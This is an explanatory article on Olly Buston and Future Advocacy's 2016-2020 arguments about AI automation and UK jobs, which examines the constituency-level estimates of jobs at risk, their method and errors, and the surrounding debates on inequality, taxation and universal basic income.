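# Olly Buston on AI, automation, jobs and economic policy

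## Olly Buston, Future Advocacy and the debate on automation they joined

Olly Buston is a British campaigner and the founder of Future Advocacy, a think tank and consultancy in London. Between 2016 and 2020 he argued in reports, articles and evidence to Parliament that artificial intelligence (AI) would take over the work of many people in Britain, that some places and groups would lose far more than others, and that neither the government nor any other party was preparing for it. He brought other people's forecasts of automation (the use of machines or software to do tasks that people were paid to do) to politicians and the public. These came from studies by academics, consulting firms and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that publishes economic research, and his own forecast can be no more reliable than those studies.

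### From anti-poverty campaigns to AI

Buston came to the subject from development work. Board Agenda's contributor profile, *Olly Buston*, describes him as a key architect of Make Poverty History, the 2005 British campaign on aid, debt and trade. He was also Europe director of the anti-poverty organisation ONE for seven years and a director of the anti-slavery movement Walk Free. *Olly Buston*, a biography from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, adds that he led Oxfam International's global education campaign from Washington and served as an Executive Director of the UK Labour Party.

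The Labour post matters because Future Advocacy calls itself non-partisan, but Buston's public criticism also covered his old party. In October 2017, when Westminster was absorbed in Brexit, Left Foot Forward's *Here's how automation will take up to 40 per cent of UK* quoted him as saying that none of the parties had "a remotely adequate strategy" for AI.

The following month, he told a House of Lords committee that the think tank focused on "maximising the opportunities and minimising the risks" of AI, both in Britain and abroad, according to the transcript published by UK Parliament. He expected AI to raise productivity and to improve medicine, public services and transport, and he told the Lords that the government's recent AI review was excellent on how to gain from the technology. But he complained that ministers had thought too little about the people, families and regions that would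 lose out.

### From occupations to tasks

John Maynard Keynes was already writing in 1930 about technological unemployment, by which he meant that people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. *The prospects for skills and employment in an age of digital disruption* (Brown, Lloyd and Souto Otero, 2018) takes this idea as the starting point of the modern literature. In the 2010s, researchers began to estimate how fast people were finding ways to save labour.

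Most of those numbers come from a 2013 study of US occupations by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne. Buston called it "classic" in his Lords evidence. *Apprentices of automation adapting career paths to ever smarter machines*, a paper from the London School of Economics, outlines the method. Frey and Osborne took descriptions of each occupation from O*NET, a US online database, and scored them on three "bottlenecks", abilities that computers found hard to match: perception and manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they first judged 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model to those judgements and used it to give all 702 occupations in their sample a probability of automation. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these accounted for 47% of US jobs.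 Many were in transport and logistics, office support and production.

The label "high risk of automation", which has caused a good deal of confusion, means that machines could probably do the job by some future date. The 47% figure doesn't account for wages, the price of equipment, the law or what customers will accept, all of which also affect whether an employer will actually replace anyone. Any errors in the 70 initial judgments also affect the figure. *Apprentices of automation* adds that high-skilled workers may have answered the source surveys more often than others, so the results may understate the insecurity of lower-skilled workers.

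The figure cited for Britain was 35% of jobs over the next decade or two. *Inequality, Education, Skills, and Jobs* (2017), a report on a meeting of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI), an informal body of MPs and peers, credits it to Frey and Osborne's 2013 study. But that study covered the United States, and the footnote cites a 2015 report by the accountancy firm Deloitte. The British figure came from later work that Deloitte did with Frey and Osborne, applying their American method to UK jobs, so it does not independently confirm the 47% figure for the United States.

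Economists soon objected that machines take over tasks, and that an occupation is made up of many tasks. A bookkeeper enters figures, which software can do, but may also chase late payers and explain the accounts to the owner. If chasing and explaining fill most of the week, the job will change but probably survive. Two bookkeepers may also do quite different work, which a single score for the occupation doesn't show. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, writing for the OECD in 2016, therefore used survey data on what individual workers do. They estimated that only 9% of jobs across 21 countries were at high risk. Economists at the accountancy firm PwC revised the task approach and estimated about 30% for the UK, the figure that PwC's John Hawksworth gave to the parliamentary group in October 2017.

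Estimates made within four years of each other, and based on much the same technology, ranged from 9% to 47%. They cover different countries, but most of the spread comes from method. Buston told the Lords that the OECD, PwC and others had "improved" on Frey and Osborne by analysing tasks in more detail. He did not say in that answer how much the estimates had changed as a result, and a listener could easily have thought the later studies had only refined the old number, when one of them had cut it by four fifths.

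He relied instead on the consulting firm McKinsey, which had studied tasks without estimating how many jobs were at risk. He said that in 60% of occupations, existing technology could automate more than 30% of tasks. That figure describes jobs that will partly change. McKinsey also found that already demonstrated technology could fully automate fewer than 5% of occupations, which fits better with jobs changing than disappearing.

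Buston then argued that the process would speed up. He pointed to Moore's law, the long-running tendency of chips to double in power every couple of years, and to the money that companies and armed forces were putting into AI. He quoted the heads of Google and IBM on their plans as evidence of this investment, as he had in an article a year earlier. Their remarks show where the money was going but are little help in judging how quickly a haulier or an insurer would buy the product and let staff go. Henrietta Moore, an anthropologist at University College London who gave evidence beside him, called his approach very valuable but warned of "considerable uncertainty". She said that many areas lacked good evidence for predictions and that extrapolating from the past was likely to be unwise.

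### Jobs lost and jobs on balance

All of these studies concern job displacement, the loss of existing jobs to automation before any new jobs are counted. The net effect on employment is the number of jobs created minus the number lost. If a town loses 1,000 call-centre jobs to automation and gains 1,200 jobs in a hospital and a warehouse, displacement is 1,000 and the net gain is 200. A dismissed call handler who cannot get the hospital job will care mainly about displacement.

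The historical record is somewhat reassuring about the net effect of automation. The APPG AI report cites Bank of England data for the UK from 1750 to the late 1900s. Over that period, labour productivity rose by an average of 1.1% a year and real wages by 0.9%, while the share of the population in work moved between 40% and 50% without a lasting trend. The usual explanation is that machines make goods cheaper, so people have more to spend, and their spending supports new industries and jobs. But averages over two centuries can hide decades of hardship for particular trades and towns, and they do not show that displaced workers themselves moved into the new jobs.

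Some of Buston's fellow witnesses thought this comfort was false. The writer Calum Chace told the same group that more than half the population would very likely be unemployable within 30 years, because AI competes with human thinking, whereas earlier machines competed with muscle. He compared workers to American horses, whose number fell from 21.5 million in 1915 to around 2 million today. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, since horses, unlike people, could not retrain and were not consumers. But it is hard to dismiss Chace's underlying point that past recoveries do not guarantee the next one.

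Buston did not go as far as Chace. He told the Lords that there was "quite a lot of agreement that a lot of jobs will be lost", but much less agreement about whether more jobs would be created and what the net impact would be. He held this position to the end of the period. In *Automation and Britain's New Political Landscape*, Pick, Chowdhury and Buston (2020) conceded that low unemployment did not support the idea that a world without work was near, although they suggested that precarious gig work might be making up for lost jobs. They also said that they did not address job creation in detail.

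His case is therefore more modest than headlines about robots taking jobs implied, and easier to defend. If displacement is large and uneven, the government has a reason to help the people and places affected even where total employment holds up. How much help they need depends on how many new jobs appear nearby, which ministers cannot learn from a forecast of displacement alone. A government that expects many needs to pay for training and perhaps some travel, while one that expects few needs to think about incomes.

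The scale of the change was also disputed, although Buston wrote in 2016 that "pretty much everyone" agreed it would be unprecedented. Brown and colleagues urged caution in reading the evidence and warned against policy that treats the effects of technology as inevitable. The historian David Edgerton told the same Lords committee that Britain had put far too much money into earlier enthusiasms, including atomic energy and the supersonic airliner Concorde. He argued that excitement about one technique has drawbacks because it steers public policy. His examples concern spending on a technology, not protection against its effects, so they are weaker evidence against retraining schemes than against confident claims about what AI will do and when.

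### "An Intelligent Future?"

Buston's first report on AI, *An Intelligent Future?*, appeared in October 2016, when Parliament was already examining the subject. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) records that Osborne gave evidence alongside Deloitte's Angus Knowles-Cutler in June. On 12 October the committee concluded that the government had no strategy for developing the skills people would need as AI spread, as Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016) reported. Buston's report added to a criticism that MPs had just made.

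Jobs were one of several subjects in the report. *An intelligent future?*, a summary by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, lists economic growth, better public services and scientific breakthroughs among the opportunities, and disruption to employment, threats to privacy and accountability, and military uses among the risks. In the report's UK survey, half of those polled supported a ban on fully autonomous weapons.

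Buston described the debate about work in a 13 December 2016 article for Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors. He divided economists into pessimists, who thought people would have little left to do once machines could handle routine intellectual tasks as well as physical ones, and optimists, who attributed such fears to a failure of imagination. He illustrated the optimists' case with the hundreds of social media jobs that had not existed ten years earlier. He also repeated an estimate, without naming its source, that 65% of children then in primary school would work in jobs that did not yet exist.

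He was less neutral about particular occupations. He wrote that the displacement of many professional drivers was a matter of "when" and not "if", and that most call-centre jobs would quite likely disappear once AI systems were good enough. By his figure, about a million people in the UK worked in call centres, in areas that had already suffered industrial decline. This anticipated the later argument about geography, in which the service jobs that had replaced factories and mines might disappear next.

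Buston's prediction about call centres is conditional, so it sets no date, and the mechanism is clear enough, since one system can serve every caller at once. His prediction about drivers needed qualification even in Future Advocacy's own work. In 2020 Pick and colleagues noted that short-haul trucking, which makes up most trucking jobs, is harder to automate than long-haul. Buston had partly hedged by telling directors that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate it in the longer term. That is reasonable advice, but it makes a forecast without dates very hard to prove wrong.

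The report recommended that the government commission detailed research into which jobs were most at risk, broken down by sector, geography, age group and gender. The government should then adopt a strategy for the coming job losses that combined retraining, job creation, and financial and psychological support. Buston also wanted schools to foster creativity, caring and adaptability alongside science and mathematics. The research proposal was more precise than the strategy, which at this stage was a list of headings with no budget or eligibility rules. Future Advocacy later attempted the geographical part of the research itself.

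A week after the article, on 20 December, Buston discussed robots and jobs on Share Radio, a British station. The synopsis in Frost (2016), *UK Think-tank Future Advocacy's founder Olly Buston discusses the possibility of robots*, opens with science fiction and then gives the 35% figure, crediting it only to "one study". Researchers at the House of Commons Library, who brief MPs, also cited the report repeatedly in their paper on AI.

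### The later record

Buston's main contributions after 2016 fall into two bursts, one in the autumn of 2017 and one in early 2020.

- 16 October 2017: he was one of eight witnesses before the parliamentary group on AI. He announced a report due the next day and hoped that local figures would make the issue easier for people to relate to.
- 17 October 2017: Future Advocacy published *The Impact of AI in UK Constituencies*, with an estimate of the jobs at high risk in each constituency of Great Britain, an area that elects one member of the House of Commons. Buston was a co-author, according to House of Lords' *Will AI affect the way we work?* (2017).
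- 14 November 2017: he gave oral evidence to the Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with Moore and the legal technology specialist Richard Susskind.
- February 2020: with Anna Pick and Areeq Chowdhury he published the briefing on the "red wall", their name for 24 historically Labour seats that the Conservatives had won in 2019.

There is no known statement by Buston on AI and work from after February 2020, though he remained in public life. According to an undated biography on the National Farmers' Union website, *Olly Buston, Chief Executive, Future Advocacy*, he had by then led policy and government relations for the chef Jamie Oliver for seven years and sat on a company's data ethics board. Future Advocacy still advertises its work on AI, including research for the NHS and the Wellcome Trust and a 2019 stunt that used faked videos of Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn to warn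 about misinformation. Its description of this work does not mention employment.

His known views on jobs therefore predate ChatGPT, released in November 2022, by more than two years. Research of the kind he wanted has since appeared with government support. Bosworth and Cárdenas-Rubio (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, examined how AI may affect the demand for labour in the UK. There is also some evidence of displacement: in 2026 Left Foot Forward reported a King's College London finding that employers whose staff were highly exposed to AI had cut employment by 4.5% between 2021 and 2025, almost entirely in routine entry-level roles. Workers in those roles are a different group from the drivers Buston had in mind in 2016, and a fall at the most exposed employers does not show how many jobs the whole economy has gained or lost.

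## How Future Advocacy estimated the jobs at risk in each constituency

Future Advocacy made its local estimates by combining two sets of figures published by other organisations. The first is a count of the jobs in each industry in each constituency, and the second is PwC's estimate of the share of jobs in each industry that machines could probably do by the early 2030s. The think tank used this method for its October 2017 report and again, with newer job counts, in February 2020.

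### The calculation

The job counts come from the Business Register and Employment Survey, which records how many people British businesses employ and in what line of work. The survey does not cover Northern Ireland, so the map shows 632 of the 650 constituencies. It also misses self-employed people outside the VAT and payroll systems. Future Advocacy left out farming because the local figures are unreliable.

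The risk rates come from PwC's *Will robots steal our jobs?* (2017), by Richard Berriman and John Hawksworth, who kept Frey and Osborne's 70% threshold for high risk. The share of jobs at high risk was 56.4% in transport and storage, 46.4% in manufacturing and 44% in wholesale and retail. It was 37.4% in administrative and support services, 32.2% in finance, 17% in health and social work and 8.5% in education.

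For each constituency, Future Advocacy multiplied the number of jobs in each sector by PwC's national rate for that sector, added up the results and divided by all the jobs it had counted:

Share at high risk = Σ (jobs in sector × PwC's rate for that sector) ÷ total jobs

The 2017 report used the same method, according to *The Impact of AI in Welsh Constituencies* (2018), the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' account of an event where the think tank presented its Welsh figures.

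Heywood and Middleton, in Greater Manchester, had the highest share of any seat in 2020. Pick and colleagues give its job numbers for four sectors, which is enough to work through most of the sum:

| Sector | Jobs | PwC's rate | Jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | 6,000 | 56.4% | 3,384 |
| Manufacturing | 5,000 | 46.4% | 2,320 |
| Retail | 3,500 | 44.0% | 1,540 |
| Business administration and support | 4,500 | 37.4% | 1,683 |
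| These four together | 19,000 | 47.0% | 8,927 |

About half of the jobs in the first three sectors are at high risk, but the figure for the whole seat is 39% because PwC's rates are much lower for the other jobs there, in schools, clinics and cafés and on building sites. If, for illustration, there were 8,000 of these other jobs with an average rate of 20%, they would add 1,600 jobs at high risk, making 10,527 out of 27,000, or 39%.

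### What the map showed in 2017 and 2020

In 2017 the share of jobs at risk ranged from 22% to 39%. Edinburgh South had the lowest share. Hayes and Harlington, the west London seat of the then shadow chancellor John McDonnell, had the highest. The Week's *Robots to replace one in five workers by 2030* puts the share there at 39.3% of 92,150 workers, or about 36,200 jobs. Buston told the Lords that the figure was high because Heathrow airport brings warehousing and driving jobs. Crawley, which contains Gatwick airport, came second with 37.8%, according to IFLScience's *These areas of the UK are most at risk from job automation*.

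Neither seat looks much like the declining industrial town that Buston usually had in mind, although he was right that many of the other highly exposed seats were in the North and the Midlands. Alyn and Deeside in north Wales is a better example. Manufacturing provided almost 35% of jobs there, and 37% of jobs were at high risk. The local news report, *Watch out Deeside the robots are coming* (2017), said robots and computers would do up to 37% of the area's jobs by 2030, which presented a measure of technical potential as a prediction. The Week's headline had the same problem, and its "one in five" was lower than the share in the least exposed seat in the country. In a YouGov poll that the Deeside report quotes, only 7% of adults worried that AI would replace their own job, and 28% worried about jobs in their area.

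The 2020 briefing estimated that 8 million jobs in Great Britain, or 27%, were at high risk. In the 24 red wall seats the figure was 32%. Pick and colleagues also grouped constituencies by settlement size. Medium-sized towns averaged 29.7% and small towns 29.6%, compared with 27.2% in the largest cities. They rightly described this difference as slight, since 2.5 percentage points amounts to 500 jobs in a town with 20,000 jobs.

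Heywood and Middleton had by then replaced Hayes and Harlington at the top. PwC's rates had not changed, so the order presumably changed because of the newer job counts. A gap of a point or two between seats is too small to support strong conclusions.

### Errors in the 2020 figures

The briefing's figure for health has a misplaced decimal point. Pick and colleagues say that 66,000 of Britain's 3.9 million health jobs are at risk, "or 17%", but 66,000 is 1.7% of 3.9 million. At PwC's rate of 17%, 663,000 jobs would be at risk.

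This could be just a typing error, but there is some reason to suspect that the wrong figure was used in the calculation. PwC's sector rates average 30% when weighted by its own employment shares. The job counts in the briefing imply that jobs are divided among industries in almost the same proportions, so Future Advocacy should also have got about 30%, rather than 27%. Using 1.7% for health would lower the national figure by two points, which is most of the gap. It would also make seats with large hospitals look safer than they should, and since many of those are in cities, part of the difference between towns and cities could be an artefact. The totals in the briefing don't show whether the 1.7% was used, but they contain another oddity, which is that the averages for all six sizes of settlement are higher than the national figure.

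LabourList's *32% of jobs in 'red wall' seats at risk of automation* added to the confusion by giving Future Advocacy's national estimate as 30%, which is probably PwC's UK figure. This makes the gap between the red wall and the country as a whole look like two points, but the briefing's own comparison gives five. The briefing also has smaller inconsistencies. It gives the retail jobs at risk as both 1.2 million and 1.3 million (44% of 2.8 million is 1.2 million), and it names the Labour Force Survey as its source in the introduction but a different survey in the methodology.

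### What the method leaves out

The calculation applies the same 56.4% rate to every transport job in Britain, whether the worker drives a forklift truck or flies an airliner. A bank's call centre and its trading floor both count as finance. Constituencies therefore differ only in their sector mix, and PwC's comparison of countries suggests that this misses a great deal. PwC's figure for the United States was 38%, eight points above the UK's, entirely because American jobs were more automatable than British jobs in the same sectors. In finance, the rate was 61% in the US and 32% in the UK, because more of the American workers did routine work for retail customers. Japan's sector mix alone would have put its figure four points above the UK's, but it was nine points below.

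Pick and colleagues themselves cite Japan as a warning and accept that sector mix may not be the most important factor in some places. If British regions differ even partly in the way countries do, the true differences between seats could be larger than the map shows. PwC put 46% of workers with GCSEs or less at high risk, compared with 12% of graduates. According to the briefing, 13% of people in West Bromwich West have a degree, compared with 52% in Kensington. The method gives two such places the same score if they have the same mix of industries, even though the one with fewer graduates probably has more of the routine jobs.

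The survey also counts each job in the constituency where the person works. Many of the 92,150 people who work in Hayes and Harlington live elsewhere, so their jobs are missing from the figure for their own MP's constituency. This is a drawback because Future Advocacy mapped the results by constituency to get MPs' attention.

The constituency estimates leave out job creation. PwC thought that new kinds of work might make up 5% or more of UK jobs by the 2030s, and that the extra income from higher productivity would create even more jobs in existing services. It concluded that the net effect on employment could be positive or negative. Pick and colleagues reported that in 2004 new types of job accounted for 8.2% of workers in central London and 4.1% in the part of northern England with the lowest share. By 2014 the London figure was 9.8%. POST, Parliament's office for science and technology,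 cites a 2021 report for the government which found that London and the South East could gain more jobs on balance than the North and the Midlands. Counting new jobs would therefore make the national picture less alarming, but it would probably widen the gap between regions.

PwC's rates also measure only what is technically possible. Berriman and Hawksworth warned that British employers had found it cheap and safe to hire more people, many of them from the EU, and so had little reason to risk money on untested machines. They also pointed to legal obstacles, such as deciding who pays when a driverless car crashes. PwC published new estimates of displacement in each sector the following year (Hawksworth and Fertig, 2018), but the 2020 briefing kept the old rates.

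Buston agreed that adoption could lag behind the technology. When the Lords asked what might hold companies back, he said that a lack of good-quality data "may be slowing take-up" and that low labour costs might slow it too. He did not connect this to the map, but employers save least by automating where wages are lowest, so some of the seats with the highest scores may be among the slower ones to change. Average pay was £485 a week in Heywood and Middleton and £429 in West Bromwich West.

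### Susskind's and McOwan's doubts, and Buston's reply

Richard Susskind, who gave evidence beside Buston, told the Lords that he found many predictions of job losses "entirely unreliable", according to the UK Parliament transcript. He objected to asking which of today's tasks a machine could do, as all the studies did. He argued that people want health rather than surgeons. A forecaster who asks whether a robot can perform surgery will miss treatments that make surgery unnecessary.

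Susskind's objection makes the figures less reliable, but it does not show that they are too high. If he is right, a job can score as safe because its tasks are hard to copy and still disappear because nobody needs those tasks any longer. He expected the 2020s to be a decade of "redeployment rather than unemployment", with much less work for people in the 2030s and 2040s. His objection also leaves a government with nothing to plan from. Henrietta Moore seemed to recognise this when she called the forecasts "evidence light" but said that they should be used because they were what was available.

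Peter McOwan, a computer scientist who appeared before the same committee later in its inquiry, called the constituency estimates his favourite piece of data, mainly because they had suddenly got politicians interested. He thought, though, that things would "probably not be as bad as that", since new jobs would open up for people flexible enough to retrain. This is a fair point about the net effect on jobs, but the map estimated only displacement. David Edgerton, in the same session, said that Brexit would probably affect young people's job prospects far more than AI, and he questioned whether Britain would or should fill its roads with driverless cars. His doubt about driverless cars bears directly on the map, because transport has the highest rate of jobs at risk of any large sector.

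Buston conceded much of this. He told the Lords that Susskind and Moore were "absolutely right" that everyone was feeling their way, and that the evidence was less accurate for areas as small as a constituency, with 50,000 or so jobs. But he thought the questions were still worth asking. He said a 55-year-old long-distance driver in Texas would not find a conversation about designing a new society very relevant, and would want to know what was going to happen to his job. He also said it was "meaningless to stop" at the figure for Hayes and Harlington, which he saw as a reason to ask why the seat came first and then to sit down with the local employers who decide on hiring and on AI.

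That is a good defence of using the map to start a conversation. It is a weaker defence of the 2020 briefing, which later used the figures to compare groups of seats and based regional policy proposals on the result. Buston also attributed the uncertainty to small samples, but the larger problem is the assumption that a national rate holds in every town, and a bigger sample would not fix that.

### Generative AI and a different map

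Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, has been the fastest-spreading technology since 2022, and it affects a different set of jobs. Focaldata's *The "collar flip".... what if class politics shifted in the UK?* (2025) repeated the constituency exercise for England and Wales. The polling company took a score for how closely the abilities each occupation needs match what AI can do, and combined it with census data on the occupations in each seat. The five most exposed constituencies were all prosperous parts of London, led by Richmond Park. The least exposed included the red wall seats of Great Grimsby and Stoke-on-Trent Central, as well as Tipton, which had been part of West Bromwich West.

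Focaldata's author called the analysis cursory, but an official analysis for the Greater London Authority supports the regional pattern. Dwan-O'Reilly (2026), in *London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence*, estimated that 46% of London's workers are in jobs where generative AI could automate some of the tasks, compared with 38% across the UK. The South East and the East of England have the next highest shares. The figure is 77% in London's finance and technology industries. Graduates, the safest group in PwC's study, are now more exposed than average.

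The old and new percentages can't be subtracted from each other because they measure different things. PwC estimated how many jobs machines could probably take over, while the exposure figures include jobs where AI may only make the worker faster. Both approaches rate office administration as highly affected. Dwan-O'Reilly found that more than 300,000 Londoners, mostly in routine administrative work, are in the most exposed group, and that workers whose highest qualifications are GCSEs or A-levels are more likely than graduates to be in it. The results differ most for transport, which has PwC's highest rate for a large sector but scores low for exposure to generative AI because drivers do little desk work. Dwan-O'Reilly expects robotics and computer vision to change the sector later. In April 2026, automated transport in Britain was still largely limited to trials and controlled sites, so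 PwC's estimate remains untested.

There is less evidence of actual job losses than of exposure. The UK Government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) cites a McKinsey finding that job adverts fell by 38% in highly exposed occupations between 2022 and 2025, compared with 21% in the least exposed. King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026) reports that adverts fell by an average of 6.1% across 39 countries in occupations with many tasks open to automation. Both findings are about hiring, not dismissals. The government's assessment adds that hospitality, which has little exposure to AI, accounted for 53% of UK job losses between October 2024 and August 2025, and that rising interest rates affected many of the same industries as AI. It does not treat AI as the proven cause.

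The wider economy shows no sign yet of displacement on the scale of 8 million jobs. IBTimes UK's *UK Unemployment Falls but Long-Term Joblessness Rises* (2026) reported that unemployment fell to 4.7% in the three months to August 2026, although vacancies also fell and long-term unemployment rose. Automation's effect on jobs may be hard to isolate over the next few years. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) records a rise in interest rates to 4% in November, during an energy shock that could itself cost jobs.

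The 2017 and 2020 estimates could still prove right, since they look ahead to the early 2030s. AI is also improving quickly, and Dwan-O'Reilly's exposure scores are based on models from early 2025, so they probably understate what current systems can do. But the job losses so far give little support to the red wall briefing's account of where jobs would be lost. The hiring figures suggest that the losses are in office work and among junior staff, and nobody has yet shown which constituencies have lost the most jobs.

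MPs are still asking how AI will affect jobs in different places. In June 2026 a King's College London researcher showed parliamentarians a new map of exposure to AI by constituency, according to CPA UK's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). According to UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), the government said in November that its new AI Economics Institute, which had received another £23 million in the Budget, would study how the effects on employment vary across regions, generations and social groups.

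## Inequality, tax and universal basic income

Buston expected AI to make Britain richer, but he worried about who would get the money. He explained this worry most fully in reply to the Bishop of Oxford, who had spent most of his life in Yorkshire, among communities recovering from the loss of mines and steelworks. The exchange appears in the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*.

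### When capital does the work

Economists divide a business's income between labour (its workers) and capital (the owners of its buildings, machines and software). Buston told the Lords that this model seemed to be "breaking down a bit". Capital used to supply the equipment and labour did the work, but he said that in future machines would do the work as well, so more of the income would go to their owners. He expected this to strain taxes and benefits too, since Britain raises much of its revenue from wages and designs much of its welfare for people between jobs.

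Suppose a warehouse company has £10 million a year left after paying its suppliers. It pays £7 million in wages and keeps £3 million for its owners. It then replaces half its staff with machines that cost £1.5 million a year. Wages fall to £3.5 million and the owners' income rises to £5 million, although the company moves no more boxes than before. The government collects less tax on wages and pays benefits to anyone who cannot find another job.

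The owners may not keep the £5 million for long. If rival warehouses buy the same machines and cut their prices, customers will get much of the gain. Buston's argument is therefore strongest where a few owners face little competition, and both of his fellow witnesses thought this likely. Richard Susskind expected very few people and organisations to own the data, software and hardware that generate most of the value. Henrietta Moore said that online platforms tended to become natural monopolies with insecure jobs around them. She said that at least 10 million people in Britain were already in very insecure work.

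The entrepreneur Azeem Azhar presented some evidence for the trend. He showed the APPG AI charts in which labour's share of the value produced in Britain was falling and the top 1% of taxpayers had taken a growing share of income since 1990. These changes began long before most companies used AI, so AI cannot have caused most of the change. Shamus Rae of the accountancy firm KPMG told the meeting that Britain was less unequal than the United States because of a "reduction at the top", which is hard to reconcile with Azhar's chart of top incomes.

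Automation can also widen the gap between low-paid and high-paid workers. The group's report cites a 2016 Deloitte analysis which found that British jobs paying £30,000 were five times as vulnerable to automation as those paying £100,000 or more. That pattern is less certain now that generative AI affects graduate jobs.

### Two futures with less work

Buston described to the Lords a "profoundly optimistic future" in which machines do more of the work and people have more time for the things that make them human. He did not think Britain was on course for it. He said the path of least resistance was "probably greater inequality, greater unemployment", with people losing their sense of purpose and communities suffering. Reaching the better future would take a huge human, social and political effort.

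People do less paid work in both of these futures. The futures differ in who receives the income from the machines and whether people find something worthwhile to do. The decline in paid work fits Buston's written statement to the APPG AI a month earlier that there would probably be less work for humans in the long term. He gave no date and accepted that the net effect on jobs was disputed, so this was a judgement about where the technology was heading.

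Azhar offered the group a more familiar choice between mass unemployment and a supply of new and better jobs, such as Java developer and Pilates teacher. A government would have to do more in Buston's hopeful future than in Azhar's, because people who flourish without a full wage need another source of income.

Azhar thought that millions of people would face financial and mental stress over the next 5 to 15 years in either case, and Rae told the group not to spend too long arguing about utopia and dystopia. Rae's advice is sensible for retraining, which helps in both, but less useful for tax, because a country where half of adults earn no wages cannot pay for its public services in the same way as one where most adults do.

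### Fascism, Brexit and the threshing machine

Viscount Ridley, a Conservative peer and science writer, reminded the witnesses that people had been giving bloodcurdling warnings about automation since the threshing machine. In 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener had predicted that computers in factories would bring "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty". Ridley said that automation had in fact increased employment throughout the period. Britain's record since 1750 supports the slightly weaker claim that the share of the population in work held roughly steady. Employment grew along with the population, so the record does not show that machines created the extra jobs.

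Susskind replied that machines would take the new jobs too this time. He had found no evidence that the roles now emerging would favour humans in the long run.

Buston answered that fascism, the Second World War and communism were arguably, to some extent, "the playing out of the great inequalities created by the Industrial Revolution". Ridley asked what had been fair about the 18th century. Buston said he was no historian, suggested that industry had disrupted some kind of equilibrium, and conceded that this "may be quite a weak answer".

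Buston's historical argument was weak, particularly on fascism. Communism grew out of criticism of industrial capitalism, but it first took power in Russia, which was still mostly agricultural. Fascists came to power in Italy after the First World War, and in Germany after that war and the Depression. Britain, the first country to industrialise, had neither a communist nor a fascist regime. But Ridley did not answer Buston's narrower point that people who do badly while total employment holds up can still vote.

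He then suggested that Brexit and Donald Trump's election were to some extent a reaction against automation "as much as against globalisation", and noted that many of the most exposed constituencies were in the North and the Midlands. The map is poor evidence for this because it is a forecast for the early 2030s, and both votes took place in 2016.

Voters might have been reacting to past automation or to fear of more. Fear was not widespread. Baroness Bakewell told the committee that 62% of people in a YouGov survey were not worried about their jobs at all. On past automation, Pick and colleagues reported that Britain had only 33 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing jobs, compared with 150 in Germany and 300 in South Korea. These figures make robots a doubtful explanation for Brexit in particular, although factories can also automate without robots.

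Buston was more careful in a 2020 paper with Pick and Chowdhury. They cited a report by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which said that Trump's victory had highlighted a divide between large digital cities and lower-tech towns. They found a similar divide in Britain, where Labour's share of voters in cities rose from 35% to 49% between 2010 and 2017 and the Conservatives' share outside cities and large towns rose from 40% to 48%. But they said it was "too early to suggest a causal link" between digitisation and voting. Towns and cities also differ in age, education and exposure to foreign competition. Buston's claim about 2016 is only a hypothesis until researchers test it by comparing places that are alike in those respects but differ in how much work machines have taken over.

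Calum Chace told the APPG AI that fleet owners would start replacing drivers with automated vehicles between 2021 and 2025, quickly putting a million people in Britain out of work, and that the panic would bring in something far worse than Trump. Automated vehicles were still mostly in trials in Britain in 2026, so the job losses he expected to cause that panic have not happened.

David Edgerton objected to this way of thinking, telling the Lords in December 2017 that it would be a disservice to tell people that AI would be the main factor in whether their children could find work. He argued that people had said much the same about aeroplanes, space rockets and information technology, and that any one technique has a small effect compared with the whole economy. He read out a 1963 speech in which Harold Wilson, soon to be prime minister, said that technological change in America was moving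 faster in white-collar work than in engineering.

Edgerton's examples are a good reason to distrust confident forecasts. Information technology fits his argument less well, though, because it changed most office jobs even if it did not cause mass unemployment. His argument also treats AI as one technique among many. Buston and Susskind thought AI would spread through warehouses, offices and hospitals at the same time, and if they are right, its effect could be much larger than that of rockets.

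### Taxing wages, robots and profits

Buston told the Lords that income tax was the second-biggest contributor to Britain's tax revenue and that it discouraged employers from hiring. Income tax is the biggest, ahead of National Insurance contributions and VAT. The mistake understates his case, because a government that relies more on taxing wages loses more revenue when wages fall.

His point about hiring applies more directly to National Insurance than to income tax. Workers pay income tax out of their wages, so it raises an employer's costs only if workers can demand higher pay to make up for it. It also falls on pensions, rents and dividends. Employers pay their own National Insurance on top of wages, which at 2017 rates added about £3,000 to the cost of a £30,000 salary. A machine that did the same job for £32,000 a year would have saved the employer money even though it cost more than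 the salary.

A government could remove this bias by taxing wages less and taxing profits, wealth or spending more. In October 2017 Buston asked for research into alternative models of income and taxation, but did not choose between these options. By 2020 Pick and colleagues wanted the government to reform income and taxation so that wealth did not gather in the few companies that own the machines. They suggested local tax relief for employers, but proposed no other specific tax change and did not estimate how much any reform would raise.

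Buston was clearer about the robot tax, a tax on machines or software that replace workers, or on the profits they bring. He thought Bill Gates, who had called for one, was being slightly flippant to start a conversation. Buston said it would be "a bit silly" to count robots and tax them, since most of the automation he had in mind was software. Such a tax would be hard to administer, because a tax office would have to decide, for example, whether a spreadsheet that saves an accountant two days a month counts as a robot. It would also discourage the investment in AI that Buston wanted the government to support. His objection does not apply to a tax on the profits from automation, which does not require counting robots, although companies can often move profits abroad.

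Susskind told the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence that a universal basic income and "a little bit of tax on a robot" did not begin to address the concentration of wealth among the owners of data and machines. When Lord St John asked whether companies should pay people for their personal data, Buston talked about consent but not payment. Susskind worried about the cost of working out what each person's data was worth and wanted society to share the gains from the machines as a whole. He called this perhaps the biggest political and economic challenge of the day, but did not say how to do it.

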